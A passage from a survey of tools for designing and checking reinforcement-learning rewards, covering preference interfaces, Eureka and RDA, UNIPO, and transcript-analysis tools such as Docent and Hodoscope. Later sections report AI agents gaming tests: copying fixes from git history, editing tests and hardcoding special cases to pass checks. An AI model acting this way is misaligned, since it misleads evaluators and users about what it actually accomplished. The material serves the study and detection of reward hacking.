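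A clip that doesn't fit its group produces false pairs. Suppose the clips in one group are worth 9, 8 and 1, and those in the other are worth 5, 4 and 3. The user prefers the first group because its average is higher. But the clip worth 1 is worse than every clip in the second group, so if the software draws three pairs and uses each clip once, one pair will always be wrong. Removing the odd clip before choosing prevents this.

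To suggest comparisons, the software trains three small reward models from different starting points and looks for places where they disagree. As Kompatscher and colleagues explain in the preprint, it scores two groups $g_1$ and $g_2$ by

$$s(g_1,g_2) = \frac{v_{\text{between}}}{r\,v_{\text{within}} + \epsilon}$$

where $v_{\text{between}}$ is the average disagreement about pairs that take one clip from each group, and $v_{\text{within}}$ is the average disagreement about pairs inside a group. The ratio $r$ is the larger group's size divided by the smaller's, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The best candidates are therefore groups of similar size whose own members raise few doubts, but whose order is uncertain.

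Users can also look for useful comparisons themselves, but they need more than the obvious ones. Early in training, most clips show a robot falling over. If the user only prefers standing to lying down, the robot learns to stand still. The user also needs to prefer crawling forward to lying still, so that the reward model rewards the steps between falling and walking.

Kompatscher and colleagues used the interface to teach three simulated robots movements for which they had no reward function. HalfCheetah learned to stand up from 601 preferences in about 35 minutes, and Hopper learned a double backflip from 1,032 in 34 minutes. Walker learned the splits from 616 preferences in 40 minutes, this time without the four reward terms from Interactive Reward Tuning.

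### Simulated judges

In a controlled comparison, Kompatscher and colleagues simulated three kinds of judge on six tasks with known reward functions. Two judged behaviours that the software chose, one in pairs and the other in groups, while the interactive judge chose its own groups. The researchers trained five policies per task with each judge. The table gives the average true reward of the final policies.

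| Task | Pairs | Groups, chosen by software | Groups, chosen by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,221 | 1,754 | 2,053 |
| HalfCheetah | 579 | 1,372 | 1,269 |
| Walker | 92 | 118 | 603 |
| Reacher | −280 | −239 | −202 |
| MountainCar | 18,059 | 18,363 | 18,259 |
| GridWorld | 762 | 712 | 770 |

The interactive judge beat pairwise comparison on every task, though only by about 1% on MountainCar and GridWorld. Results on the harder tasks varied greatly between runs. On HalfCheetah, the interactive judge's results had a standard deviation of 1,583, larger than their average.

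Kompatscher and colleagues report that the interactive judge led to 69.3% higher reward than pairwise comparison, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.009). Groups chosen by software led to 41.3% higher reward than pairwise comparison, and the interactive judge to 28.0% higher reward than those groups, but neither difference was significant. These percentages are probably differences on the normalised scale used to combine the tasks, where 100% is the interquartile range of the final rewards, since 41.3 and 28.0 add up to 69.3. If they were ratios, the interactive judge's advantage over the groups chosen by software would be only about 20% (1.693/1.413 ≈ 1.20). If they are differences, the policies gained about 0.69 interquartile ranges rather than 69% more reward.

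Some of the gain comes from collecting more preferences. Pairwise comparison produced 400 preferences on average, the interactive judge produced 690, and the groups chosen by software produced 1,209. When Kompatscher and colleagues held the number of preferences equal, the normalised reward was 0.58 for pairwise comparison, 0.92 for the interactive judge and about 0 for the groups chosen by software. The interactive judge's lead over pairwise comparison was no longer significant (p = 0.078), and the groups chosen by software did significantly worse than pairs. A preference derived from a group therefore seems to improve the reward model less than one from a direct comparison, unless somebody chooses the groups well.

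The interactive judge had an unrealistic advantage because it picked groups by their true average returns, aiming for an even spread from bad behaviour to good. A real user has to find that spread by clicking through an abstract chart and watching clips.

### Ten experts and a hopping robot

Kompatscher and colleagues then recruited ten people who used reinforcement learning in their work and had at least a year's experience. Each trained Hopper with both the pairwise and the interactive tool, in an order that varied between participants. After half an hour learning to use the tools, they gave feedback in seven three-minute rounds with each tool.

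| Measure | Pairwise tool | Interactive tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of preferences | 204 | 381 |
| Preferences that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average true reward of the final policy | 648 | 1,043 |

Nine of the ten participants gave more preferences with the interactive tool. However, each comparison of two groups produces several preferences, so the 381 preferences came from fewer separate judgements. The lower error rate is more encouraging. Comparing groups could have produced more errors, since one odd clip in a group creates false pairs, but people seem to find it easier to order two fairly uniform groups than two single clips.

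The interactive tool's final policies earned 60.9% more reward on average, but Kompatscher and colleagues state that the sample is too small to claim statistical significance. The tool produced the better policy for seven of the ten participants. If the tools were equally good, chance alone would favour it for seven or more participants about 17% of the time. The average also depends heavily on one policy that earned more than 2,500, as the other nine averaged below 881.

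The expert who trained that policy also had the second-best result with the pairwise tool, so individual skill probably explains some of the difference. Others gave more preferences with the interactive tool but still got a worse policy. Participants rated the interactive tool higher for efficiency and usefulness but lower for ease of use, and several found it mentally demanding.

The institute's publicity was less cautious. In the subtitle of its news item *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) claims a 60% improvement to "a popular method for fine-tuning AI models". Later in the item, it changes this to "up to 60%" and notes that there were few test subjects. The figure compares two averages, so "up to" is wrong, and it comes from one simulated one-legged robot, so it doesn't support the general claim in the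 subtitle. Kompatscher and colleagues warn that their circular display might not scale to behaviours with thousands of dimensions, such as a language model's, and recommend showing fewer than 200 clips per round.

The researchers also told the experts to prefer clips in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to use its height to break ties. This rule let the researchers count errors, but it means the study measured how efficiently people can convey a goal that somebody else has defined. Designers often discover part of the goal while looking at the behaviour, and an overview might be especially useful for that. Testing this would require a different experiment, such as one in which participants train a robot to move in a way they like and then judge the result against other policies without knowing which is theirs.

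The two error rates also show why a tool shouldn't assume the same $\beta$ for every kind of feedback. People may be reliable when they compare groups, less so when they compare single clips, and biased in another way when they give ratings. *RLHF-Blender* (2023) introduced open-source software for studying such differences. Its interface shows samples of an agent's behaviour and accepts several types of feedback, which it translates into a standard format and passes to a reward model. Researchers can vary only the type of feedback in an experiment and estimate how irrational or biased people are with each.

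### From reward settings to action patterns

Some tools keep the reward settings in view and help users see which actions they encourage. *ACMViz* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents a visual analytics system for a lunar lander. The system displays landing trajectories and sequences of actions from different stages of training, so users can relate the reward settings to patterns in behaviour. Cheng and colleagues used these patterns to diagnose and improve the rewards for different control targets. Their evidence comes from case studies with deep learning experts.

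Sequences of actions can reveal a problem that a picture of the final state wouldn't show. Two landers may both come to rest on the pad, one after a steady descent and the other after firing its side engines back and forth all the way down. The second pattern gives a designer reason to check the fuel penalty, but it doesn't prove that the penalty is too small, because a lander that hasn't finished learning may also fire its engines needlessly. The designer can compare stages of training, and if the firing fades as training continues, the reward may be fine.

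For a single decision, a change in reward weights can be linked exactly to a change in action. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) estimates how much of each of three reward features would follow from each action available to a player. The action's value is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by its reward weight. In one example, with weights of 1.0, −0.5 and 0.2, the best action is to move backward and to the right. When the last weight is raised to 1.0, the best action is to move forward and to the right. Since only that weight changed, the forward move must lead to more of the third feature than the backward one.

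The recalculation needs no retraining, so a coach could try many tactical preferences in a few seconds. But the feature amounts, like reward bars, assume that play continues as before. The paper therefore calls the recalculation a sensitivity analysis and distinguishes it from re-estimating the values under a new reward.

### What the user cannot choose

A map of behaviours is useful only if behaviours that are close together on it also seem similar to the user. Dynamic time warping compares the numbers in the state, most of which may be irrelevant to the user. Suppose a robot arm carries a full cup, and the cup's tilt is one of 20 state variables. Two rollouts with almost identical arm movements land next to each other on the map even if the cup spills in one. A user who watches only the clean rollout may approve the whole cluster. The time-series bands would reveal the problem only if the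 user looked at the band for tilt.

Kompatscher and colleagues measured this kind of distortion over ten runs in an environment with a known reward, by checking how much that reward varied within each cluster. It varied significantly less in the clusters from their tree than in clusters found on a t-SNE map or on one made with principal component analysis, an older method for reducing many dimensions to two. This counts against the t-SNE map in Interactive Reward Tuning, although an algorithm found the clusters on the maps, and a person drawing a box around dots might do better or worse. The result also depends on the reward, since clusters that suit someone who wants a robot to run far may be much less suitable for someone who wants it to run quietly.

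Clip length matters too. In one second, the vibrating soccer player taps the ball five times, which a viewer could easily mistake for close control. The fault becomes obvious only after the player has stayed in place for a while. Kompatscher and colleagues acknowledge that longer clips give the reward model more information but are harder for people to judge.

A user also can't choose a behaviour that the software never generated. Interactive Reward Tuning shows only behaviours that a policy produces under some weighting of the existing reward terms. Visiting the checkpoint just once lies under the envelope, so no weighting produces it, and a designer who wanted that behaviour wouldn't find it on such a map even if more dots were added.

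The map can at least show when no sampled rollout behaves as the user wants. Suppose a wildfire reward counts only timber and the cost of fighting fires, and the user filters for rollouts with fewer than five smoky days a year. If no dots remain, the software may have sampled too few weight settings, or no weighting of timber and cost may keep the smoke down. Sampling more weight settings near those that produced the least smoky rollouts would help distinguish these explanations. If the number of smoky days still doesn't fall, the reward probably needs a term for smoke.

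A learned reward model can sometimes fill such a gap without anyone writing a formula. If people consistently reject smoky rollouts and the state includes smoke, the model can learn to penalise it. But the reward model in Kompatscher and colleagues' software learns from states and actions, while users judge videos. If smoke appears in the video but not in the state, the model cannot directly represent what people dislike. It may treat their choices as noise, or it may penalise something that often accompanies smoke, such as letting fires burn at all.

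## Language models as authors of rewards and as the systems trained

Interactive Reward Tuning can find good weights for a reward, but a person has to write the reward terms first. A language model can write them as code from an English description of the task. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automates the whole working cycle by having the language model also revise its code using the training results. The paper cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error.

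### How Eureka writes a reward

Eureka gives GPT-4 the task description and the part of the simulator's source code that defines the state and action variables. It then repeats a loop:

1. The language model writes 16 candidate reward functions, each of which also reports its reward terms separately.
2. The software trains a policy on every candidate that runs without errors.
3. It scores each policy with a fitness function, such as whether the robot completed the task, and keeps the best candidate.
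4. It lists the fitness and the value of each reward term at intervals during training.
5. The language model reads this list and the best candidate's code, and writes 16 new candidates.

Eureka writes 16 reward functions in each round of a search. Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each per task, so Eureka could try up to 400 reward functions for one task. Writing 16 at a time makes it likely that at least one will run. If each had a 30% chance of running, all 16 would fail 0.3% of the time.

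The term statistics help the language model decide what to change. For the vibrating soccer player, a fitness of zero goals would show only that the reward had failed. Seeing the touch term climb to 300 while the goal term stays at 0 also suggests why. When Ma and colleagues removed the term statistics and gave the model only the fitness, the average score on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

In one published example, a robot hand has to turn an object. The first draft of the reward rose with the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, which is probably a mistake, since the fingers have to touch the object to turn it. The revised version rewarded closeness instead, made the reward for correct rotation more sensitive, and added a penalty for spinning too fast.

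Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. They report that it outperformed expert-written rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. In their detailed results, Eureka matched or exceeded the experts on all nine tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other. Those 24 tasks are also 83% of the total, so the reported figure appears to include ties.

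The training settings had been tuned for the expert rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka also had an advantage, because it chose its rewards using the same fitness function that Ma and colleagues used for the comparison, while the expert rewards stayed fixed. Designers using Eureka still have to specify what they want, but in the fitness function instead of the reward. If the fitness function checks only whether a package arrives, Eureka may choose a reward that trains a robot to throw it.

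### How Reward Design Agent judges behaviour

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, found that Eureka produced this kind of behaviour. Their system, RDA, therefore also analyses images of what the robot does, using GPT-5, which accepts images as well as text.

RDA starts with an instruction, the simulator's code and an image of the scene. GPT-5 divides the instruction into subtasks, about five for a simple task and ten for a long one. It then writes several candidate rewards, each a weighted sum of terms that range from 0 to 1. RDA trains a policy on each candidate and records three rollouts per policy.

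For each rollout, GPT-5 receives a series of images, the reward code and the values of the reward terms over time. It describes what the robot does in each subtask, including anything unnatural, then gives a score of 1 for success, 0.5 for partial success or 0 for failure, with reasons. If the robot fails a subtask, GPT-5 also marks the later ones as failed unless there is clear evidence otherwise. RDA keeps the candidate with the highest average score, even if another candidate completes the task more often.

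GPT-5 then changes the reward code to correct the failures it described, and it can also reword the subtask that contributed most to the unwanted behaviour. After five rounds, RDA returns the best reward it has found.

In the published example, a simulated humanoid was instructed to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a goal. In one early rollout, the robot leaned its torso against the package to push it. GPT-5 scored the subtask of placing both hands on the package at 0.5 and noted that the hand-contact reward was only 0.14 at one step and 0.25 at another. It concluded that the reward for moving the package had outweighed the reward for using both hands.

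GPT-5 responded by multiplying the forward-motion reward by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. If one hand scores 0.9 and the other 0.1, a forward-motion reward of 0.6 shrinks to 0.06, so the robot gets almost no forward-motion reward for pushing with one hand. Increasing the weight on hand contact would have been a weaker fix, because the robot could still have received the full forward-motion reward while leaning on the package.

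However, the instruction doesn't mention hands. GPT-5 added that requirement when it wrote the subtasks, although a robot that leans on a package is also in contact with it. Most designers would probably agree with the addition, but one who wanted the robot to push with its shoulder would notice the problem only by reading the subtask list.

The scores are also fairly generous. The seven subtask scores for this rollout average 0.64, even though the robot crouched for almost all of it and the simulator never registered a successful delivery.

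### RDA compared with Eureka and human-written rewards

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm and four whole-body tasks for a humanoid. They gave Eureka the same language model, instructions and computing budget as RDA. They also trained policies on the benchmarks' detailed, human-written rewards and on a sparse reward given only for success.

The success rate comes from each simulator's own test. For the alignment rate, GPT-4.1 watched five videos of each policy and rated how well they followed the instruction, four times per video. Lee and colleagues give these averages in their charts:

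| Reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Human-written, detailed | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Human-written, sparse | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The paper's text instead gives 0.25 and 0.08 for the detailed human-written rewards on the humanoid tasks, but those rewards are far behind either way.

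The two automatic methods, RDA and Eureka, performed similarly on the tabletop tasks, although only RDA learned to plug a charger into a socket. On the humanoid tasks, RDA followed the instructions more closely but succeeded less often than Eureka, so a designer who cares only about task success might reasonably prefer Eureka.

The package task shows the difference most clearly. Eureka's robot threw the package to the goal and had an alignment rate of 0.28. Its success rate was probably close to 1, because Eureka averaged 0.50 over the package and charger tasks and didn't solve the charger task. Neither the fitness score nor the statistics for the reward terms revealed the throw. RDA's robot also reached full success early in the search, when its alignment was only 0.30, but its alignment rose to 0.68 in later rounds.

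Lee and colleagues tested which parts of RDA matter by adding them to Eureka one at a time, again on the package and charger tasks. Starting each round from the previous best policy raised alignment from 0.31 to 0.35. Most of the gain came from adding the analysis of rollouts, which raised alignment to 0.82. Dividing the task into subtasks then raised alignment only to 0.84, but it raised success from 0.83 to 1.00.

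But no people rated the videos. RDA chooses its rewards using a language model's judgement of how well the robot followed the instruction, and the alignment rate is another language model's judgement of the same thing. Eureka doesn't optimise for such a judgement, so the measure favours RDA. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for the ratings to reduce this bias, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 both come from OpenAI and may overlook the same faults. GPT-5 also receives only 20 images per query, or one for every 25 steps of a 500-step humanoid episode, so it could miss a quick kick.

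The comparison with human-written rewards was also unfair. The humanoid benchmark has no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own, which the people who designed the benchmark's rewards never saw. RDA could also revise its rewards over five rounds, while the human-written ones were fixed. RDA did better than these existing rewards, but a person with the same time and computing resources might also have improved on them.

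A complete RDA search takes 20 to 40 hours on a GPU for a tabletop task and 240 to 360 hours for a humanoid task, whereas a designer using MyoInteract can test one reward in 36 minutes. Trying fewer candidates in each round of the RDA search saves time, but success on the package and charger tasks fell from 1.00 to 0.20 when the number of candidates was cut from eight to one.

### What the person can inspect and change

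Both systems can run without anyone's approval, so a designer has to choose to look. The material they produce can reveal different kinds of error:

| Material | What it can reveal | What the designer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | a goal that nobody mentioned | the wording |
| Subtask list (RDA only) | a requirement that the language model added | a subtask |
| Reward code | a reversed sign or a missing variable | any term or weight |
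| Term statistics | one term that dominates the others | that term's weight |
| Videos | bad behaviour that no term measures | the instruction, or feedback in plain English |

Reading the code can be useful, but it isn't enough on its own. In one published RDA reward for the charger task, all the terms except success add up to at most 6.8 points per step, and a robot that held the charger just outside the socket could collect up to about 6.6 of these. Plugging the charger in adds 8 points. If the episode continues afterwards, the robot collects those 8 points at every step, so it should plug the charger in. But if the episode ends at success, the robot gets at most 14.8 points on that step and nothing more. Hovering for three steps then yields more, even with the discount factor of 0.95 that Lee and colleagues used. The reward code doesn't specify when the episode ends, so a reviewer has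 to look for that rule elsewhere.

A designer can't validate a generated reward by checking that it resembles a handwritten one. Ma and colleagues found that most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards, and a few that performed much better correlated negatively with them.

Eureka can also use human input. When Ma and colleagues started the search from a human-written reward, the resulting reward outperformed both the original and Eureka's unaided attempt on every task they tried. They suggest that people tend to know which variables matter but are less skilled at turning them into a reward. In another experiment, a person described in words how a humanoid robot's running should change, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. Twenty people unfamiliar with the project then compared videos of this robot and one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large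 majority preferred the robot trained with human feedback, although it ran slightly slower. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable.

This is evidence that a person's comments can improve a generated reward and that other people can see the improvement, but it doesn't measure how often people catch errors. The 20 viewers compared two videos, whereas a designer often has only one policy and nothing better to compare it with. The viewers also didn't read code, which may be harder, as it was for many participants in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. Researchers could measure error detection by planting a known fault in some generated rewards and counting how many designers find it from the code, statistics and videos.

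### When the policy is a language model

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and a rollout is a complete response or a long session in which the model runs programs and reads their output.

A formula based on speed or distance can't measure the quality of an essay, so developers may instead use a reward model trained on people's preference comparisons. For mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can compare the final answer with a known one or run a set of tests. For work that no program can check, developers can write a rubric (a list of criteria) and have another language model score each response against it.

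These rewards can all be misspecified. A checker that rewards passing tests also rewards a model that edits the tests so they pass, and a rubric that gives a point for citing a source may reward an invented source. Revising a rubric is as easy as rewriting a sentence, but the designer still has to find out how the trained model responds.

*UNIPO* shows how the training algorithm turns a reward into changes in the model. A radial chart displays the whole training run, with one ring for each measure, such as reward or response length. The user selects a step and sees the model's responses. Tokens are green if the next update will make them more likely and pink if less likely. Clicking a token opens the formula with that token's numbers filled in.

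In GRPO, one of the five algorithms that UNIPO covers, the model writes several responses to the same prompt. Each response's reward $r_i$ becomes an advantage, which is usually calculated as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The algorithm makes a response's tokens more likely if the response's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In one of UNIPO's examples, the model has to find the larger of two numbers with a difference of 3 and a sum of 31. Every response in the group gives the correct answer, 17, and earns a reward of 1, so the advantages are all zero. UNIPO shows the tokens in white, and the model learns nothing from this prompt.

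The same calculation strongly reinforces a rare exploit. Suppose the model attempts a programming task eight times and passes the tests only once, by editing them. That response gets an advantage of about 2.6, and the seven honest failures get about −0.4. UNIPO would mark the exploit in green, because its colours show the direction of the update, not whether the response deserved its reward. If the model later edits the tests in all eight attempts, the tokens turn white, just as they do when every answer is correct.

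UNIPO displays logs from training runs, and its built-in examples come from a small Llama model trained on mathematics problems. Users can load their own logs, add a new algorithm's formula, and compare two algorithms side by side. They can't change the reward within the tool. To see the effect of a different reward, they have to train a model elsewhere and load the new log. The paper illustrates the tool with two hypothetical users, so it provides no evidence about how well real students or researchers understand the displays.

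### Searching transcripts for reward hacking

A designer can watch a robot fall over in a few seconds, but a language model working as an agent leaves a long transcript of text, commands and program output. According to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)*, a single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. At roughly three words for every four tokens and 250 words a minute, a person would need ten hours to read 200,000 tokens. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, generates thousands of transcripts in its tests, each the equivalent of dozens of pages, according to its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. Average pass rates are quicker to read, but they don't show whether a model solved a task or found a way around it.

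Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, uses language models to do most of the reading of agent transcripts. In a typical search described in Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a database query selects 100 transcripts, a language model summarises the agent's mistakes in each one, and another language model groups the summaries into five to ten categories. The user can see the query and the prompts, and can require approval before each reading step. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, the final report cites the runs behind every claim, so a user can check it against the original transcripts.

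People disagree about what counts as "cheating", so a search for it needs a more precise definition. Transluce explains that Docent can help the user turn the word into a detailed procedure for a language model to apply. People can also label some of the runs themselves and compare their labels with the model's verdicts. This check matters because a language model asked how two transcripts differ is likely to report a difference even if there isn't one. Transluce recommends using a model's comparisons of transcripts to propose hypotheses but not to confirm them.

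Transluce reports that some people also use Docent to look for unwanted behaviour in rollouts during reinforcement learning. AISI offers an open-source alternative, Inspect Scout, and explains step by step how to use it in *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*.

These searches work best when the user already has some idea what to look for. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix software bugs. Some agents used the command `git log`, which lists past changes to a project, to find the official fix and copy it. When Zhong and colleagues showed this action to the language model Claude Opus 4.6, it called the command "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after they gave it a report of the exploit.

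Their tool, Hodoscope, looks for unusual behaviour without a definition of cheating. It breaks transcripts into single actions, has a language model summarise the purpose of each one, and places similar summaries close together on a map. It then compares groups, such as different models on the same test. For group $g$ out of $K$, it calculates

$$\Delta_g(p) = f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f_{g'}(p)$$

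where $f_g(p)$ is the density of that group's actions at point $p$ on the map. The map shows areas with a high $\Delta_g$ in red, and the user clicks on points there to read the original actions. Hodoscope can also suggest an order for reviewing actions, which favours red areas but spreads the choices across the map.

### What the comparison found

Zhong and colleagues applied Hodoscope to more than 63,000 actions from three sets of tests. In Commit0, an agent has to rewrite code that the test's creators have removed from a software project. The map showed a cluster of `git` commands that was unusually common for one model, MiniMax-M2.5. The creators had left the project's history in place, and the model was finding the original code there and copying it. The maintainers removed the history and ran the tests again:

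| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

All ten scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that there were only 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 dropped from eight solved tasks to three, and each of the other models solved two fewer. A drop of two tasks could be partly chance. The evidence against MiniMax-M2.5 is much stronger, because its score fell further and the reviewers had read the actions in which it copied the code. Its average running time also rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds, as one would expect if it now had to write the code itself.

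These agents were being tested, so the results don't show how often training had rewarded them for copying. But a developer who used the original Commit0 score as a training reward would have rewarded copying.

Hodoscope also found known exploits in two other sets of transcripts. ImpossibleBench gives agents programming tasks that they can't pass honestly. The map showed GPT-5 editing tests, adding special cases and keeping hidden variables to get past the checks. In a SWE-bench evaluation of the model iQuest-Coder, the agent again read `git` history, although this made up only 2% of its actions.

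To estimate how much reading the tool saves, Zhong and colleagues used strict rules to identify clear examples of hacking. They then recorded the average position of the first such example in each review order:

| Test | Hodoscope | Hodoscope without group comparison | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 62 | 91 |
| SWE-bench, iQuest-Coder | 3 | 4 | 29 |

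Hodoscope's order reached an example 6 to 23 times sooner than a random order did. But comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other tests, Hodoscope did almost as well with the map of a single group, so the comparison may matter less than the paper suggests.

The measurement also depends on reviewers recognising hacking when they see it. Someone who reads a single `git log` command might consider it routine, just as Claude did. Zhong and colleagues needed less than ten minutes and at most 12 actions to identify the problem each time, but they had built the tool and didn't test it with other reviewers. Hodoscope may also miss an exploit that every group uses equally often, because $\Delta_g$ is then close to zero.

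Once people have identified an exploit, they can describe it to an automatic judge. Adding examples found with Hodoscope to the judges' prompts improved the weaker judges on ImpossibleBench. Their probability of rating a random case of hacking as more suspicious than a random honest case rose by up to 6.5 percentage points.

Developers of such judges need labelled transcripts to test them on. *MALT* (2025), a dataset from the AI evaluation organisation METR, includes 103 examples in which a model tried, unprompted, to bypass or ignore a task's constraints. It also includes runs that METR confirmed as harmless, for comparison. METR found the 103 examples through human labelling, keyword searches and investigations of odd scores, so their number doesn't indicate how common hacking is. Hacks that use ordinary words and produce ordinary scores are probably under-represented, and a judge could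 do well on the dataset while missing them.

In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, the speaker suggests using findings such as a confirmed exploit to create better reward signals. For example, a developer could subtract points whenever an automatic judge detects copying. But the judge then becomes part of the reward, and training will favour any form of copying that it fails to detect. The Commit0 maintainers instead kept the scoring rule and removed the history, so the agents had nothing to copy.

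## Errors people make when tuning rewards, and checks that catch them

When an agent misbehaves, most designers change the reward and train again. The 92% figure for trial and error that *Eureka* cites comes from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 24 experts. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues asked researchers how they had designed their published driving rewards. All eight teams that described their process had drafted a weighted sum of terms and adjusted it until their algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. Interactive tools speed up this process and any mistakes it tends to produce.

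### The Hungry Thirsty study

Booth and colleagues studied reward tuning with a small task called Hungry Thirsty, in which an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and scores a point for each step on which it isn't hungry. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is at the food and isn't thirsty. On each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 and then has to return to the water. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A designer could copy the score by assigning 1 to the states without hunger and 0 to the others.

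The 30 participants came from four American research universities and included 17 PhD students and seven advanced undergraduates. All had used or researched reinforcement learning or taken a course on it. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings. They tried 4.1 reward functions on average, and 97% added hints to the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain score.

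Booth and colleagues then used value iteration to compute the best policy under each submitted reward, so the learning algorithm couldn't affect the result. In the easiest layouts, with food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards produced a policy that did the task as well as possible. Only 14 also did so when the food and water were farthest apart. The other 16 rewards (53%) didn't express the task.

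One participant's reward looks perfectly sensible:

| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry only | 0.5 |
| Thirsty only | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1.0 |

Suppose the food is three steps from the water. On a good trip, the agent earns 0.5 for each step there, 1 for each of about nine meals before it gets thirsty, and −0.05 for each step back. That comes to 10.35 points in 15 steps, while drinking for 15 steps earns 7.5. But if the food is nine steps away, a good trip takes 27 steps and earns 13.05 points, while drinking for 27 steps earns 13.5. The agent also has a 61% chance of getting thirsty before it reaches the food. The best policy is therefore to stay at the water and go hungry.

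The numbers rank the four states correctly but don't account for how long the agent can spend in each one. Most participants (83%) described the reward as a ranking of how good each state is, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Booth and colleagues consider this mistake the main cause of the invalid rewards. A tool could make it easier to notice by displaying the total reward collected in each state, since most of this agent's reward would come from standing at the water.

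### Rewards that suit one algorithm

A reward can also be overfit if it works well with the algorithm and settings the designer used but worse than another reward across a wider range of algorithms and settings. To test how common this is, Booth and colleagues trained agents on thousands of reward functions, ranked the rewards by how well the agents did the task during training, and repeated this under different conditions. A rank correlation of 1 between two conditions would mean that the rewards ranked in the same order, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

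| Conditions compared | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithms PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Five other pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

These correlations are very low, but overfitting does not explain all of the disagreement. Each score is an average over only ten agents, so the scores are noisy, and noise lowers correlations. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is optimal, so a reward may fail at a discount factor of 0.5 because it then defines a different problem.

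In the most extreme case, one reward gave 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes with the DDQN algorithm, but only 107 with A2C. Extreme results are usually partly luck, so Booth and colleagues ran the comparison another 30 times. The gap shrank but remained large, with averages of about 139,000 steps for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C. Of all the rewards tested, the plain task score worked best for both PPO and A2C.

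The participants' own choices showed a similar pattern. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on the rewards each person had tried, using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layout, 15 (68%) had passed over a reward that did much better with at least one algorithm. The threshold for "much better" was low. It was 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes, or an average of four steps per 200-step episode, and someone with three discarded rewards had nine chances to reach it across the three algorithms. But some of the gaps were far larger. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

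The study also encouraged participants to overfit their reward functions to one algorithm. Participants could win a $10 bonus if their agent finished in the top ten, and the researchers trained each agent with the participant's own algorithm and settings, so a reward function could earn the bonus even if it suited only that algorithm. Teams on many real projects have the same incentive, because they have one algorithm and want it to work.

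### What a faster cycle changes

Booth and colleagues didn't vary how quickly people could retrain, so the benefit of a faster cycle is inferred, though fairly clear. Someone who sees after five minutes that the agent is going hungry beside the water can fix the reward that afternoon, and may learn something about the task that they couldn't have learned by studying the reward's four numbers.

Designers who stop at the first reward that looks right are more likely to accept a bad one as they try more rewards. If a bad reward has a 5% chance of looking fine in the few clips the designer watches, a designer who tries up to 13 bad rewards has as much as a 49% chance of accepting one. MyoInteract lets a designer try up to 13 rewards in a day. Each edit also fits the reward more closely to whatever the current algorithm happens to do well in the cases on screen.

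Knox and colleagues accept trial-and-error tuning of shaping rewards if the designer keeps them separate from the true reward, because shaping is only there to help the algorithm learn. They also accept edits to the true reward if the behaviour has changed the designer's understanding of good performance. They object when a designer changes the definition of the task because an algorithm is struggling with it. An editing tool could help by asking the user to store the shaping and true rewards separately, and by recording the reason for each edit.

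### Checking a driving reward on paper

Designers can find some errors without training an agent. Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and developed eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first four means there is a problem, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

| Check | What to look for |
|---|---|
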